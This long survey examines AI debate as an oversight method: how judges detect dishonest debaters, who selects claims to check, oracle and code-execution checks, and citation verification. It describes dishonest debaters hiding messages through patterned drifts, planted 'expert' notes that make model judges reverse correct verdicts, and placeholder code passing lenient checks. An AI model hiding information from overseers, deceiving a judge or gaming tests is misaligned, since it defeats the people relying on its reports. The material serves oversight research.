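Averaging tends to cancel random errors but not a steady nudge in one direction. With a window of 100 rounds, the judge can detect a drift one-tenth the size of the smallest error that a challenge to a single report can catch. Holland and colleagues prove that a debater who nudges every report by at least 1/(d√N) wins at most 1 time in 150. An honest debater with a correct claim still wins at least 60% of the time.

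This requires the judge to check every round in the window. The window must also be longer than 256 rounds before the proof covers any of the nudges that were safe under the original rules. Even then, the proof does not cover smaller nudges, and a debater could presumably keep the average near zero by alternating nudges up and down on a schedule that an informed reader could decode. Holland and colleagues claim only to limit the strategy they studied, not to keep transcripts free of hidden information.

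Adapting the check to quotations would be difficult. In the mathematical protocol, the judge can sample each step to learn what an unbiased report would have been. To detect slanted quoting, the judge would need a similar way to tell which passages an unbiased debater would have chosen, and a string matcher doesn't provide one.

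## Who decides what is checked, and how judges use the result

A string matcher can check every quotation in a debate because each check takes very little compute. Asking people whether a scientific study has a serious flaw, or asking a model whether a long document supports a claim, takes more time or money, so a protocol needs a rule for which claims to check. The rule can be to check every claim, or to let the opponent or the judge choose.

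Suppose a dishonest debater makes 40 factual claims, and the verdict depends on the one that is false. Checking all 40 will find the false claim if it is a kind the checker can test. An opponent who knows the facts needs only one check. A judge who can check five claims and has to pick them at random has a 12.5% chance of finding it.

| Who picks the claims | Who bears the cost | What escapes |
|---|---|---|
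| Nobody, because the checker tests every cited item | The designer, who pays for each check, and honest debaters whose sound citations fail | Claims without a citation, and genuine citations that mislead |
| The opponent | The opponent, who has to inspect everything, and the judge, who settles one dispute | Errors that the opponent misses, can't locate or prefers to leave alone |
| The judge | The judge, in time and attention | Anything the judge doesn't think to ask about |

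Real protocols can mix these approaches. Khan and colleagues built a checker that runs on every tagged quotation, but they also told each debater to point out when the opponent's argument had no direct quotations, which covers some of what the checker can't detect. Checking everything takes a lot of computation when a model has to read a source for each check, as with citation checkers for retrieved documents.

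### When the opponent calls for a check

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras let one debater stop the debate and demand a check. Holland and colleagues later studied this protocol for hidden messages. One debater, A, works through a long task step by step. The opponent, B, can abort at any step to claim that A has just made a mistake. The judge then checks only that step. B wins if the step is wrong; otherwise A wins. If B never aborts, the judge accepts A's final answer.

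One example is a review of the research on whether caffeine helps college students learn. The instructions are to find the relevant studies, drop any with clear methodological flaws, keep only randomised trials that measured final exam results after at least six weeks, and combine the results statistically. Debater A does this and records its reasons at each step. Suppose A drops a study and estimates a 75% probability that a person would see a clear flaw in it. Debater B thinks the study is sound and aborts the debate. Human raters then examine the study. A wins if the share who see a clear flaw is close enough to 75%, and otherwise B wins.

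The raters look at one study, however many the review covers. Similarly, a rater could help check a long legal contract by reading a fixed number of sentences. But a fixed amount of work can still be large. Even if an error in the individual judgments could shift the probability of the final answer by no more than the size of that error, the protocol's formula would require about 20 million samples of the disputed step. A practical version would have to use far fewer raters and accept a weaker guarantee. For example, if 75% of all raters would see the flaw, a random sample of 20 could easily include 13 or 17 who see it instead of the expected 15.

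B does most of the work because it has to examine every step to find the one worth challenging. People settle disputes only while the models are in training. Once the system is in use, no person checks anything and users trust A's output unless B objects, so they accept a wrong answer whenever B misses the mistake. B can challenge only one step at a time, unless the designer adds something like the test for patterns of small errors that Holland and colleagues propose.

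A challenge decides the whole debate, so A risks losing with every false step and B with every frivolous objection. This rule makes sense for a computation, where one wrong step can change the result, but it would be too harsh for most arguments in prose. In the debate about "Stalemate in Space", it would have given the win to the wrong answer because of one false claim on a side issue.

In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe a milder rule from experiments with human debaters at OpenAI in 2019. Each debater presents an argument, then lists objections to the other's. A debater can either challenge an objection or concede it, in which case it becomes part of the argument. The next round is about one of the challenged objections, and whoever wins the last round wins the debate. A debater can therefore correct a mistake without losing, and risks losing only by defending it.

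Under these rules, a debater can also question a copy of the opponent from an earlier point in the debate and quote the answer. In one example, a dishonest debater says there are two primes "between 5 and 10". The honest debater asks a copy what "between" means, and the copy answers above 5 and up to 10. That range contains only one prime, 7, and the dishonest debater can no longer switch to a definition that includes 5. The questioning takes none of the judge's time unless a debater quotes from it. The quotes are also easy to check, because the protocol has a record of the opponent's words.

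An opponent has to locate a mistake before challenging it. Barnes and colleagues treat an argument as correct if the opponent can't show a flaw in it. They acknowledge that a dishonest debater can exploit this rule by making an argument so large that the honest debater knows it is wrong somewhere but can't find where.

One response is to let the opponent sample. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, imagine a debater who claims that most of the correct papers in a field support some assumption, and that two-thirds of all the papers do. If the majority claim is false, at most half of the papers really support the assumption. The debater must then have misreported at least

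2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6

of all the papers. An opponent who picks at random from the papers that supposedly give support will therefore hit a misreported one with probability (1/6) / (2/3) = 1/4. Ten such picks from a large field would expose the lie about 94% of the time, and the opponent doesn't need to know in advance where it is.

Sampling fails if the debater claims that 50 papers out of 99 give support. One misreported paper would reverse the majority, so the opponent would have to check all 50. A chain of 50 steps that must all hold is just as fragile. Li and colleagues let the opponent win by showing that an argument is this sensitive to small errors. They consider this restriction natural when each item depends on fuzzy human judgment. But if the true count is 50 out of 99, the honest debater needs a different argument.

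The odds of catching a lie also fall when checking one claim requires breaking it into further claims. With three levels and a 1/4 chance at each, a single run catches the lie with probability 1/64, so it takes about 190 runs to be 95% sure of catching it. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better if its only information about how human judges decide comes from putting questions to them.

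All of these schemes need a capable opponent. *How to Avoid Debate* objects that debate assumes two equally able models, one of them truthful, which may not be realistic. The reading-comprehension results support part of this objection, since a debater who overlooks decisive lines in a short story will also overlook mistakes worth challenging.

### When the judge asks the questions

A judge who does the checking doesn't have to rely on a debater's opponent to notice a lie, but has to decide what to ask while knowing less than either debater. In April 2026, a researcher working alone published an experiment on this arrangement, in which a few checks made the judges worse at judging.

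Claude Opus 4.6 wrote page-long descriptions of three invented continents, including their politics and history. The researcher then generated 106 questions, each with a correct answer and a plausible wrong one, that required combining several facts. One question is whether a blockade strengthened or weakened the Ossene Compact's economy relative to its rival, the Taran Confederacy. The correct answer is that it strengthened the Compact, which took up iron smelting while the Confederacy lost 60% of its toll revenue. The wrong answer is that it weakened the Compact, which had to develop a costly substitute for bronze while the Confederacy kept control of the mountain passes.

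Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, read the description and debated for three rounds. They debated each question three times, for a total of 318 debates. The judge was either another copy of the same model or the much smaller Llama 3 8B. The judge could not read the description, but it could ask an "oracle" whether the text supported an assertion from the debate. The oracle was another copy of the 70B model that had the text and answered "yes", "no" or "not addressed". The researcher varied how many queries the judges could make on the same debates. The table shows how often the dishonest debater won.

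| Judge | No queries | 1 query | 2 queries | 5 queries | 20 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.9% | 8.8% | 9.4% | 5.3% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 18.6% | 21.4% | 26.1% | 23.0% | – |

With the larger judge, misleading wins rose from about 6 with no queries to about 30 with two. Five queries were better than two but still worse than none. The researcher tried 20 queries on only 39 debates, and did not try them with the smaller judge because its context window filled up when it asked many questions.

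To find the cause, the researcher read the debates that a judge had got right without queries and wrong with them. In about 60% of the larger judge's cases, it had asked about a true or roughly true statement by the honest debater, and the oracle had rejected it. For example, the judge asked whether the text stated that a group called the Directorate had paid a penalty of 200 units of iron "without dispute". The text records the payment but does not mention whether anyone disputed it. The oracle answered "no", which made the honest debater look unreliable over two unimportant words.

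The smaller judge made a different mistake in about 80% of its cases. It asked about a statement by the dishonest debater that was true but irrelevant, and when the oracle confirmed the statement, the judge concluded that this debater had the better argument. In the blockade debate, for example, a judge could ask whether the Confederacy kept control of the passes, and the oracle would say "yes". That is true whichever answer to the debate question is correct, so it wouldn't help the judge decide.

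Extra information can't make a judge less accurate on average if the judge weighs it correctly, since the judge could always ignore it. Suppose a judge is 98% sure that the honest debater is right, or odds of 49 to 1, and the oracle then rejects one of that debater's central claims. If the oracle rejects 90% of false claims but also 10% of true ones, the rejection should divide the judge's odds by 9. That leaves odds of 5.4 to 1, so the judge should still be 84% sure of the honest debater, but a judge who assumes the oracle is never wrong would switch sides.

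### How far to trust the limited-query result

The first number in the table is the most surprising, because the larger judge was right 98% of the time without being able to check anything. If the debaters had been perfect liars, it could only have guessed. In the debate published with the results, the dishonest debater accepted that iron output had overtaken the old bronze output and argued about what this had cost. A judge could often decide such a debate from the reasoning alone. Checks could therefore correct few errors but could introduce many. The same queries might have helped a great deal against a debater trained to invent facts.

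The models were also weak by 2026 standards, and a better oracle would have avoided many of the false rejections. The smaller judge's results with one and five queries are close to its result with none, so the differences may be due to chance. The larger judge's jump with one or two queries is too large to attribute to chance, even though the 318 debates covered only 106 questions.

The perfect score with 20 queries is much weaker evidence. If the dishonest debater's true chance of winning had stayed at 5.3%, there would still have been about a 12% chance of no misleading wins in 39 debates. If it had been 1.9%, as with no queries, that chance would have been almost half. So we can't tell from the experiment whether many queries are better than none, but it does give good reason to doubt that a few queries are necessarily better than none.

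### Judges who ignore a failed check

A judge can also give a failed check too little weight. Khan and colleagues found that, with their first instructions, a model judge believed unverified quotations as readily as verified ones. They showed this by editing finished debates on 150 questions, removing the labels in some versions and changing one debater's labels from "verified" to "unverified" in others. The judge was about equally accurate in every version, whichever debater's labels they changed.

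Khan and colleagues then rewrote the instructions to explain the quotation system more explicitly and to tell the judge how to take the labels into account while thinking. After this, the judge's accuracy was high when the dishonest debater's quotations were labelled "unverified" and low when the honest debater's were. The new instructions reduced but did not remove the model judges' tendency to believe unverified quotations, which the paper still lists among their biases.

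The edits changed only the labels, so when the stricter judge turned against the honest debater, it was rejecting real quotations because of a false label. Rejecting any quotation labeled as failed is right when the checker is a string matcher, which passes every exact copy. With an oracle like the one in the limited-query experiment, trusting the label in the same way would make the honest debater lose debates it should win. How much a failed check should count depends on how often the checker is wrong, and a judge can't work that out from the label.

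### Citations and endorsements that sway model judges

Model judges also respond to signs of authority that nobody has checked. *The Silent Judge* (2025) gave GPT-4o and Gemini pairs of responses with invented author labels, then swapped the labels. The judges most preferred responses attributed to an expert, followed by a human, a language model and an unknown source. On creative writing, swapping "human" and "language model" changed how often Gemini chose the first response by 22 percentage points, and how often GPT-4o did by 16. Both also favoured responses dated 2025 over those dated 1950. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) reports the same order of preference, and its judges almost never mentioned the labels in their written reasons, so reading a judge's explanation is a poor way to detect this bias.

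References have a less predictable effect. Khurana, RN and Kumar (2026), in *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, tested seven models on true and false claims from law, medicine, science and general knowledge, with a real citation, a fabricated one or none. Adding any citation raised every model's error rate, averaged over true and false claims. A fabricated citation raised the error rate on true claims by 3 to 22 percentage points. On false claims, it made three models more accurate, as if they had treated it as a sign that the claim was false, and three less accurate. The journal's prestige made little difference.

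The models in that experiment answered prompts rather than judging debates, and another model graded most of their answers. If the result also holds for debate judges, an honest debater who cites the wrong source for a true claim may do worse than one who cites nothing. Even real citations raised the error rate on true claims in six of the seven models, so removing fabricated citations would not remove the whole effect.

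Judges that can investigate still show this deference. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, studied model judges that can run code, query databases and inspect files to decide whether an AI agent has completed a task. The researchers added a note to some of the tasks claiming that a domain expert had reviewed the work and reached a verdict, which was always the opposite of the judge's verdict without the note. Across four judges and five sets of tasks, the note led judges to reverse up to 40% of their correct verdicts. In one case, a judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had moved to their new location, but failed the work because, according to the note, an expert had failed it.

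The two Claude models among the judges investigated, stated the right conclusion and then deferred to the note in 67% and 75% of these reversals. Both were also more likely to defer when they had taken more steps to investigate. That may be partly because harder tasks need more steps, but it gives little reason to expect that extra queries alone would help. Notes had more effect when they were confident rather than tentative, and when they were attributed to an expert rather than an AI judge. A note that named a source without asserting anything had about as much effect as irrelevant text of the same length.

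Brown and colleagues tried four remedies on one of the Claude judges. The table shows how often the note overturned a correct verdict and how often it corrected a wrong one.

| Remedy | Correct verdicts overturned | Wrong verdicts corrected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 30% |
| A one-line warning not to defer to earlier verdicts | 5% | 12% |
| A requirement to cite evidence for each criterion | 16% | 19% |
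| Written advice drawn from the judge's past mistakes | 8% | 13% |
| A second pass that rejects unsupported "fail" verdicts | 16% | 29% |

The warning worked best and required almost no resources, but it also made the judge ignore many correct notes. Brown and colleagues wrote it knowing what kind of note the judge would receive, so it would probably work less well against an unfamiliar appeal to authority. The experiment had no opponent to point out that the expert's verdict contradicted the files.

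### Design choices

For reliable tests that take few resources, such as quotation matching, the best choice is to check everything and tell the judge plainly what a failure means. Swapping the labels, as Khan and colleagues did, is an easy way to find out whether the judge has understood. For tests that take many resources, the opponent can usually choose which claim to check better than the judge can, if the opponent is skilled enough to find the mistakes. A debater should also be able to concede a minor error, so that the dispute stays on claims that affect the answer.

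If the judge can make queries, the debaters should see the results and have a chance to reply. In the limited-query experiment, the judge consulted the oracle without hearing from the debaters again. An honest debater could have explained that the Directorate did pay the penalty, or that control of the passes was never in dispute. Replying would take at least one more turn, and nobody appears to have tested it with these debates.

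The checker could also return the relevant passage along with its answer. A judge who saw that the text recorded the payment would have had less reason to distrust the honest debater. Splitting a claim into parts before checking it would also help, because "paid the penalty" would pass even if "without dispute" did not. The oracle had a separate answer for things the text doesn't mention, but it didn't always use it. A designer should therefore measure how often the checker answers "no" when it should answer "not addressed", and give the judge that error rate.

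Unchecked names, dates and endorsements are better left out of what a model judge reads, unless the question depends on them. If they have to stay, it is worth warning the judge against deference, even though the warning may suppress some useful corrections. Before relying on any of these arrangements, a designer should run the same debates with the checks switched off. Without that comparison, the 94.7% accuracy with five queries in the limited-query experiment would have looked like a success.

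## Executed code and calculations as evidence

When debaters disagree about a program or a calculation, one of them can cite the result of running code instead of quoting a passage. The debater submits the code and an input to a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits time and memory and that neither debater controls. The sandbox runs the code, and the judge sees the code, the input and the output.

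Running a debater's code in a sandbox shows that the code gave a particular output on a particular input, just as checking a quotation shows that the words appear in the source. It doesn't show that the input is typical or that the code tests what is being debated. For example, a debater could submit a program that only prints "All 20 tests passed", and the judge would see those words. The sandbox should therefore run the disputed program itself, from a copy that neither debater can edit, and show the judge the raw output.

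Running code can supply some evidence that quotations can't, such as a count of the calm and stormy days in the ship's log. The judge still has to ask how the program identifies calm days. If it searches for the word "calm", it will include an entry that says "no hope of calm", and the total will be the number of entries containing the word, not the number of calm days.

### A dispute over a sorting function

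Suppose the question is whether the Python function `sorted(set(xs))` correctly sorts any list of whole numbers into ascending order. `set` removes duplicates, so a number that appears twice in the list appears only once in the output.

The debater defending the function shows 20 runs on lists without duplicates, and every output is correct. The opponent shows one run, in which the input 3, 1, 3 gives 1, 3 instead of 1, 3, 3.

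The opponent wins because the claim is about every list. If R(x, f(x)) means that the output f(x) is right for the input x, the claim is

∀x R(x, f(x)),

and a single x for which R fails makes it false. The 20 passing tests leave every other list open. Tests can prove a claim like this only if they cover every possible input, as 256 tests would for a function that takes a single byte.

Passing tests is some evidence that a function works if nobody chose the inputs to make it pass. If a function fails on a fraction p of inputs, it passes n random tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A function that fails on 5% of inputs would pass 20 random tests about 36% of the time. The sorting function would almost certainly pass all 20 if each test were a list of five numbers drawn at random from one to a million, because only about one such list in 100,000 would contain a duplicate. A debater who picks the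 tests can make sure the function passes, just as a consultant can pick favourable quotations.

A counterexample proves the code wrong only if the input is allowed and the output breaks the requirement, and running the code in a sandbox doesn't establish either condition. Suppose a dishonest debater tests a correct sorting function on 10, 9, 2 and gives the expected output as 10, 2, 9. The function returns 2, 9, 10, and the test fails only because the debater put the expected numbers in alphabetical order. The debater could also test a list that contains a word, although the question mentions only whole numbers.

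The judge doesn't need an expected output to check the result of a sorting function. The result is right exactly when no number is smaller than the one before it and every number appears as often as in the input. A program that neither debater wrote can test both conditions on any list. If it tested only the first condition, it would accept the faulty function, and even a function that always returned an empty list.

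In *ScaleBox*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had a model classify 34,757 Python problems and found that 14.6% were unsuitable for comparing a program's output with one stored answer. Most of these had several right answers, as when a program sorts people by age and two are the same age. On such problems, exact comparison rejected 59% of the dataset's own correct solutions. Zheng and colleagues instead had AI models write a checker for each problem. On 27 difficult problems, the checkers accepted 90% to 96% of correct programs but also 12% to 16% of wrong ones.

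Some newer systems separate finding a counterexample from confirming it. In *Beyond the Verdict* (2026), a model that judges a program can run its own tests, and must then submit a verdict, a diagnosis and a small program that prints one test input. Checks hidden from the model determine whether the input is valid and whether the judged program fails on it. *VeriContest* (2026) ensures validity in advance by using input generators with a machine-checked proof that they produce only valid inputs.

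When two debaters defend different programs, a valid input on which the programs give different outputs could be useful evidence. *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding* (2026) trains a model to find such inputs. If the problem has only one right answer, at least one of the programs must be wrong, though the difference alone doesn't show which.

### Debates in which nobody ran the code

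Researchers have mostly studied debates about code without letting the judge run it. In the pilots that *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes, people with no programming experience had to decide which of two outputs a function gives for a certain input. Running the function would have answered the question, but the researchers wanted to imitate a judge who can't understand the subject. They dropped the project in that form, mainly because GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus were too bad at arguing for wrong answers to easy questions.

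In *Inference-Time Generative Debates on Coding and Reasoning Tasks*, Elasky and Nakasako (2026) let the debaters choose their own positions. They used Python tasks from BigCodeBench+ (their cleaned version of an existing benchmark) and ARC-AGI puzzles, in which the solver infers a rule that transforms coloured grids. GPT-5-mini debated with the weaker GPT-5-nano as judge, and Qwen3-8B debated with Qwen3-4B as judge. In some debates both debaters proposed solutions, and in others one proposed a solution and the other criticised it. The judge could find both debaters right or both wrong. The researchers ran the code to score the verdicts, but the judge saw only the solutions and the arguments.

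Debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 comparisons, tied in four and did better in one. In nearly every condition, the judge did at least as well when it saw the solutions with no arguments. The judge did worst in coding debates between two GPT-5-mini proposers, where it endorsed wrong solutions 90% of the time, compared with 39% after consultancy and 30% with no arguments. Elasky and Nakasako thought that a judge that sees two confident debaters answer each other's objections tends to conclude that one of them must be right.

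Three months later, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reported better results with other models and harder tasks. One debater proposed a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and the judge decided whether the solution was correct. The tasks were 976 competitive programming problems from CodeContests+ and 120 logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. The table shows how often the judge was wrong.

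| Task | Debaters | Judge | Wrong after consultancy | Wrong after debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 19.5% | 12.1% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 18.1% | 16.9% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 23.6% | 22.4% |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 19.2% | 8.3% |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.3% | 19.3% |

The improvement was clear for the larger Qwen models, Gemini and Claude, but could have been due to chance for the other two pairs. Where debate helped, it mainly stopped judges from accepting wrong solutions. *When does debate help a weak judge?* later added mathematics problems, on which accuracy rose by 5.0 percentage points for gpt-oss and 2.5 for the larger Qwen pair.

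Debate's benefit on code also depended on the judge. Elasky and colleagues measured it with macro-F1, a score that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. For the larger Qwen pair, debate scored 14.0 points higher than consultancy. The gap fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt for the judge, and to 3.3 with the original prompt and a judge as strong as the debaters. In both cases consultancy's score improved while debate's stayed about the same.

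Nobody executed code during these debates either. The critic and judge worked through the programs in prose, and hidden tests determined afterwards which solutions were right. Working in prose sometimes went well. In one problem, a program had to build a tree with a given number of nodes and a given total of subtree sizes. The critic pointed out that a three-node tree must have a total of at least 5, but that the program would accept smaller totals. The judge then constructed its own failing case. When it judged the program without the critic, it had tried only the sample inputs and one trivial case, and had accepted the program.

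In other debates the models invented the results:

- A critic correctly said that a program failed on the input 0, but gave the wrong output for it. The program prints 4, and the right answer is 1. The judge claimed that the code had a special rule for 0, which it doesn't, and accepted the program with 99% confidence.
- Another critic rejected a correct program after leaving out a step that updates a variable. When the proposer pointed out the missing step, the critic repeated the same calculation.
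- A judge overruled two debaters who had both correctly accepted a program. It described a bug that the preceding line of code prevents, then gave two contradictory outputs for the same example, neither of them the real one.

Running the code in a sandbox would easily have exposed all three errors. Critics wrongly rejected a correct solution in 3.0% to 10.7% of code debates, compared with 0.8% to 1.7% of logic debates. Elasky and colleagues attribute the difference to how easily a false account of a program's behavior can sound plausible to someone who isn't running it. But a sandbox can't choose the input, and the critic in the tree problem helped most by showing the judge what kind of input to try.

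These studies can't tell us how often a determined liar would succeed, because the proposer and the critic could both win. A commenter on *When does debate help a weak judge?* objected that this setup is closer to a grader with extra steps than to adversarial debate. The authors accept that their format is not adversarial and plan to test a competitive version too. To measure what execution adds, they could run that version with and without a sandbox, assigning one debater to defend a program known to be faulty.

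### When the tests are wrong or too weak

Running the code wouldn't have settled every case, because some of the benchmark's tests were faulty. In their later paper, Elasky and colleagues trace the 90% figure from the GPT-5 debates to faulty tests and unclear task descriptions. If both debaters write valid code and a faulty test rejects it, a judge who accepts the code is recorded as having been fooled.

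One BigCodeBench task is to produce a series covering a range of dates, including both end dates. For 1 to 10 January, the series should have ten entries, but the test requires nine. Both debaters' solutions produced ten, and the judge accepted them, but they failed the test. Another test requires a program to leave three files all named "txt", which would overwrite one another.

Elasky and Nakasako's first audit found broken tests in 171 of the benchmark's 1,140 tasks and ambiguous descriptions in 208. Their repairs raised judge accuracy by 20 to 25 percentage points. A second audit, in which AI models did most of the reviewing, flagged 646 tasks. It recorded 358 faulty tests and 243 tests so weak that a trivial or dummy program would pass them.

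Faulty tests are particularly dangerous if debaters can cite code runs. A critic can truthfully show that a valid program fails the official test, and the judge will see a real failure from a trusted sandbox. The proposer then has to explain why the test is wrong, which may be harder to follow than the reported failure. But these disputes also helped the researchers find the faults, because an unclear task is often the reason two capable debaters disagree about a program.

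Weak tests cause the opposite error. In *More with Less* (2026), AI systems translated scientific programs, and an automatic check compiled each translation, ran it and compared its output. Another model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, then reviewed 999 translations more strictly and judged that 117 of them (11.7%) had passed the check but were wrong. Of these, 31 contained placeholder code instead of a real implementation, 28 had numerical errors, and 25 skipped verification. The review never reversed a rejection, so by its standard the automatic check erred only by being too lenient. The 11.7% figure is based on one model's judgment, which may also be wrong in some cases.

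A debater could cite any of those 117 runs as proof that the translation works. An opponent who reads the code could point to the placeholder, or run the program on an input where the placeholder gives the wrong answer.

### Judges that can run code

A judge with its own sandbox can run code itself, without waiting for a debater to cite a run. Researchers have tested such judges mainly outside debate, on choosing the better of two answers or grading an AI agent's work. In a sample of 34 judges with tools, *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that code execution and search were the most common.

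Running code can help a judge with tasks as simple as counting. *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two letters that had to be entirely in capitals and contain the letter O at least 40 times. A judge without tools counted 23 and 20, decided that both fell short, and preferred the second because it supposedly had more. A judge that wrote a program counted 58 and 60. It also found that the second letter wasn't all in capitals, so it correctly chose the first.

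The gains vary greatly by task. Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025), in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, made 310 pairs of solutions to hard programming problems, each with one correct solution and one incorrect solution from GPT-4. A strong judge chose correctly 38% of the time without tools and 72% with them. Without tools, it did worse than guessing because it tended to prefer GPT-4's code, perhaps for its style. On easy coding problems, where judges were already right more than 97% of the time, tools reduced accuracy by up to 9%. They gave mixed results on mathematics, and on one difficult set the best judge used no tools.

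In that system, the final judge saw only the conclusion OpenAI's code interpreter produced from its runs. A judge who reads a model's summary of a run has to trust the model as well as the sandbox.

Xu and colleagues studied whether judges know how to use the tool. The table shows how often each judge picked the better of two answers.

| Task | Qwen3-8B, no tool | Qwen3-8B with tool | Qwen3-8B trained to use the tool | Gemini 2.5 Flash, no tool | Gemini 2.5 Flash with tool |
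|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH) | 80.2% | 85.2% | 94.0% | 85.5% | 87.5% |
| Python problems (MBPP-Plus) | 57.8% | 54.3% | 68.8% | 86.5% | 85.2% |
| Harder coding (CodeJudgeBench) | 60.8% | 54.9% | 69.3% | 66.5% | 66.3% |
| Checkable instructions (IFEval) | 58.4% | 60.8% | 80.8% | 75.0% | 84.0% |

Without training, the tool made Qwen3-8B worse on both coding tasks, where code execution might seem most useful. To judge a program by running it, the judge has to think of an input that would expose a bug and know the correct output for it, neither of which is needed to count letters. *CodeJudgeBench* (2025) is intended for judging code without running it, partly because running large numbers of programs is expensive.

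Some of the improvement after training came from practice at judging. Xu and colleagues therefore trained another judge on the same data without code execution. The judge that could run code did better on reasoning and following instructions, while the other did slightly better on chat and safety.

Tools seem to help more when the judge can inspect what an AI agent has done. In *AJ-Bench* (2026), letting judges use tools raised their scores by about 13 points on average across three kinds of task. *OpenComputer* (2026) compared a model judge with checks its designers programmed for each task. The programmed checks agreed with people on 113 of 120 tasks, and the model judge agreed with them on 95. The model judge had to work from screenshots, which might show only part of a terminal window, while the programmed checks could read the software's state directly.

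Debaters could propose test inputs and argue about the correct outputs, and the judge could run the program on those inputs. The judge might then not need to invent tests. This would suit a judge like the untrained Qwen3-8B, which seems to need help choosing what to run. None of these studies tested this arrangement.

### Machine-checked proof

A machine-checked proof can establish that a claim holds in every case, including those that tests don't cover. The debater writes the claim in a formal language such as Lean and supplies a proof, and a small, trusted program checks every step. If the proof passes, the formal statement follows from its definitions and assumptions, regardless of who wrote the proof or how long it is. *VeriContest* applies the same idea to software, using Verus, a tool that checks Rust programs against formal specifications.

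The formal statement may still not match the question. For example, a debater might prove that the sorting function's output is in ascending order for every list. That proof can be valid even if the function loses duplicates, because the statement doesn't require the output to keep every number. A judge who can't read the formal language has to rely on someone else to explain what the statement means.

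*Understanding Tool-Augmented Agents for Lean Formalization* (2026) measures this problem for mathematical statements that AI models translated into Lean. The researchers checked that each translation compiled, then asked GPT-5.2 whether the translation was faithful to the original. Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with almost all the approvals. A human expert then rated 3 of 138 approved translations as unfaithful. This error rate is low, but the expert could see GPT-5.2's scores, which may have influenced the ratings. The audit also left out the translations GPT-5.2 rejected, so it can't show how many of those were faithful.

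A debate about a formal statement can still be much easier to judge than one about the whole proof, since the statement is usually far shorter. An opponent who thinks the sorting statement is too weak can again use a counterexample, showing that a function returning an empty list also satisfies it. A judge can understand that objection without reading the proof.

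## Retrieved sources and fact-checking tools

Running a program or checking a proof usually can't settle a debate about medicine, history or the news, so the debaters have to cite documents, often from a collection as large as the web. A string matcher can still confirm that a quotation is exact, but only if it has the right document, and the document itself may be wrong.

DeepMind's GopherCite was an early attempt to make a language model back up its answers with quotations. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz et al., 2022) describes how the model searched the web and gave each answer with a passage copied word for word from a page. Human raters judged whether the answer was plausible and whether the passage supported it. On a set of factual questions, 80% of the answers met both standards, and on a set of questions asking for explanations,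 67% did. When the model could decline the third of the questions where its confidence was lowest, the figures rose to 90% and 80%.

Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* that GopherCite's training reward came from a second model, which predicted whether each quoted passage supported the claim. The quotations were exact, but whether they supported the claim was still a model's judgement.

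Menick and colleagues also warned that a well-supported answer can be false. They tested GopherCite on questions designed to draw out popular misconceptions, where a page that repeats a misconception can be cited to support it.

### From a claim to a checked source

Suppose the station in the Holt story were real, and a debater claimed that Holt kept the pilot out because of fever, citing a newspaper article with the sentence "Holt refused the pilot entry because of fever." Checking this citation takes more steps than checking a quotation from a single known story.

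| Step | What it settles for the article | What can do it |
|---|---|---|
| Find the source | Whether the article exists | A program, if the reference is precise |
| Match the passage | Whether the article contains the sentence | A program |
| Judge relevance | Whether it concerns this station and this visit | A model or a person |
| Judge support | Whether the sentence bears out the claim | A model or a person, or a program for some narrow facts |
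| Judge reliability | Whether the reporter could have known Holt's reason | A model or a person, helped by rules about sources |
| Look for contrary evidence | Whether other documents give a different reason | The opponent, or a further search |

The article passes the first four steps. If the reporter copied the reason from Holt's official report, it is still false.

For a web address, a program can do the first step by requesting the page and checking that the server returns it. Leung and colleagues used this check in a benchmark made from one long report on 25 topics, to which they had added deliberate errors. The links worked for 98.4% of the citations, but the cited page supported the claim in only 18.4%. The researchers kept the second figure low to make the test hard, so it doesn't show how often real citations fail, but it does show that a working link is little evidence that the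 page supports the claim.

References to books and papers are harder to check, because a reference with a misspelt name or the wrong year may still point to a real work. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) compared a structured verifier's labels with labels assigned by hand to 50 citations, and the two agreed on only 46%. Adding a model judge raised agreement to 96%, but only six of the citations were fabricated, so labelling every citation real would have given 88%. The combined system's typical mistake was to label a real citation fabricated.

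Models can perform badly when they check citations without human help. *GhostCite* (2026) gave 13 models 100 bibliographic entries, half of them invalid, and let the models search online. They averaged 38% accuracy, worse than guessing. The only model to score above 50% caught all 50 invalid entries, but it also rejected 44 of the 50 valid ones.

Once the checker has the document, matching a quotation is as simple as it was for a story. But a larger collection gives a debater more chances to find a meaningless match, especially for short items such as numbers. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) examined numbers in papers written by AI research agents. A check that only looked for a matching value accepted 87% to 95% of the claims whose stated source was wrong or whose source nobody could find. A stricter check also scored whether the number came from the result that the paper named. On a separate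 test sample, 95% of the claims it certified were sound, but it certified only 34% of the sound ones. If a debate accepted only certified claims, the honest debater would lose most of the available evidence.

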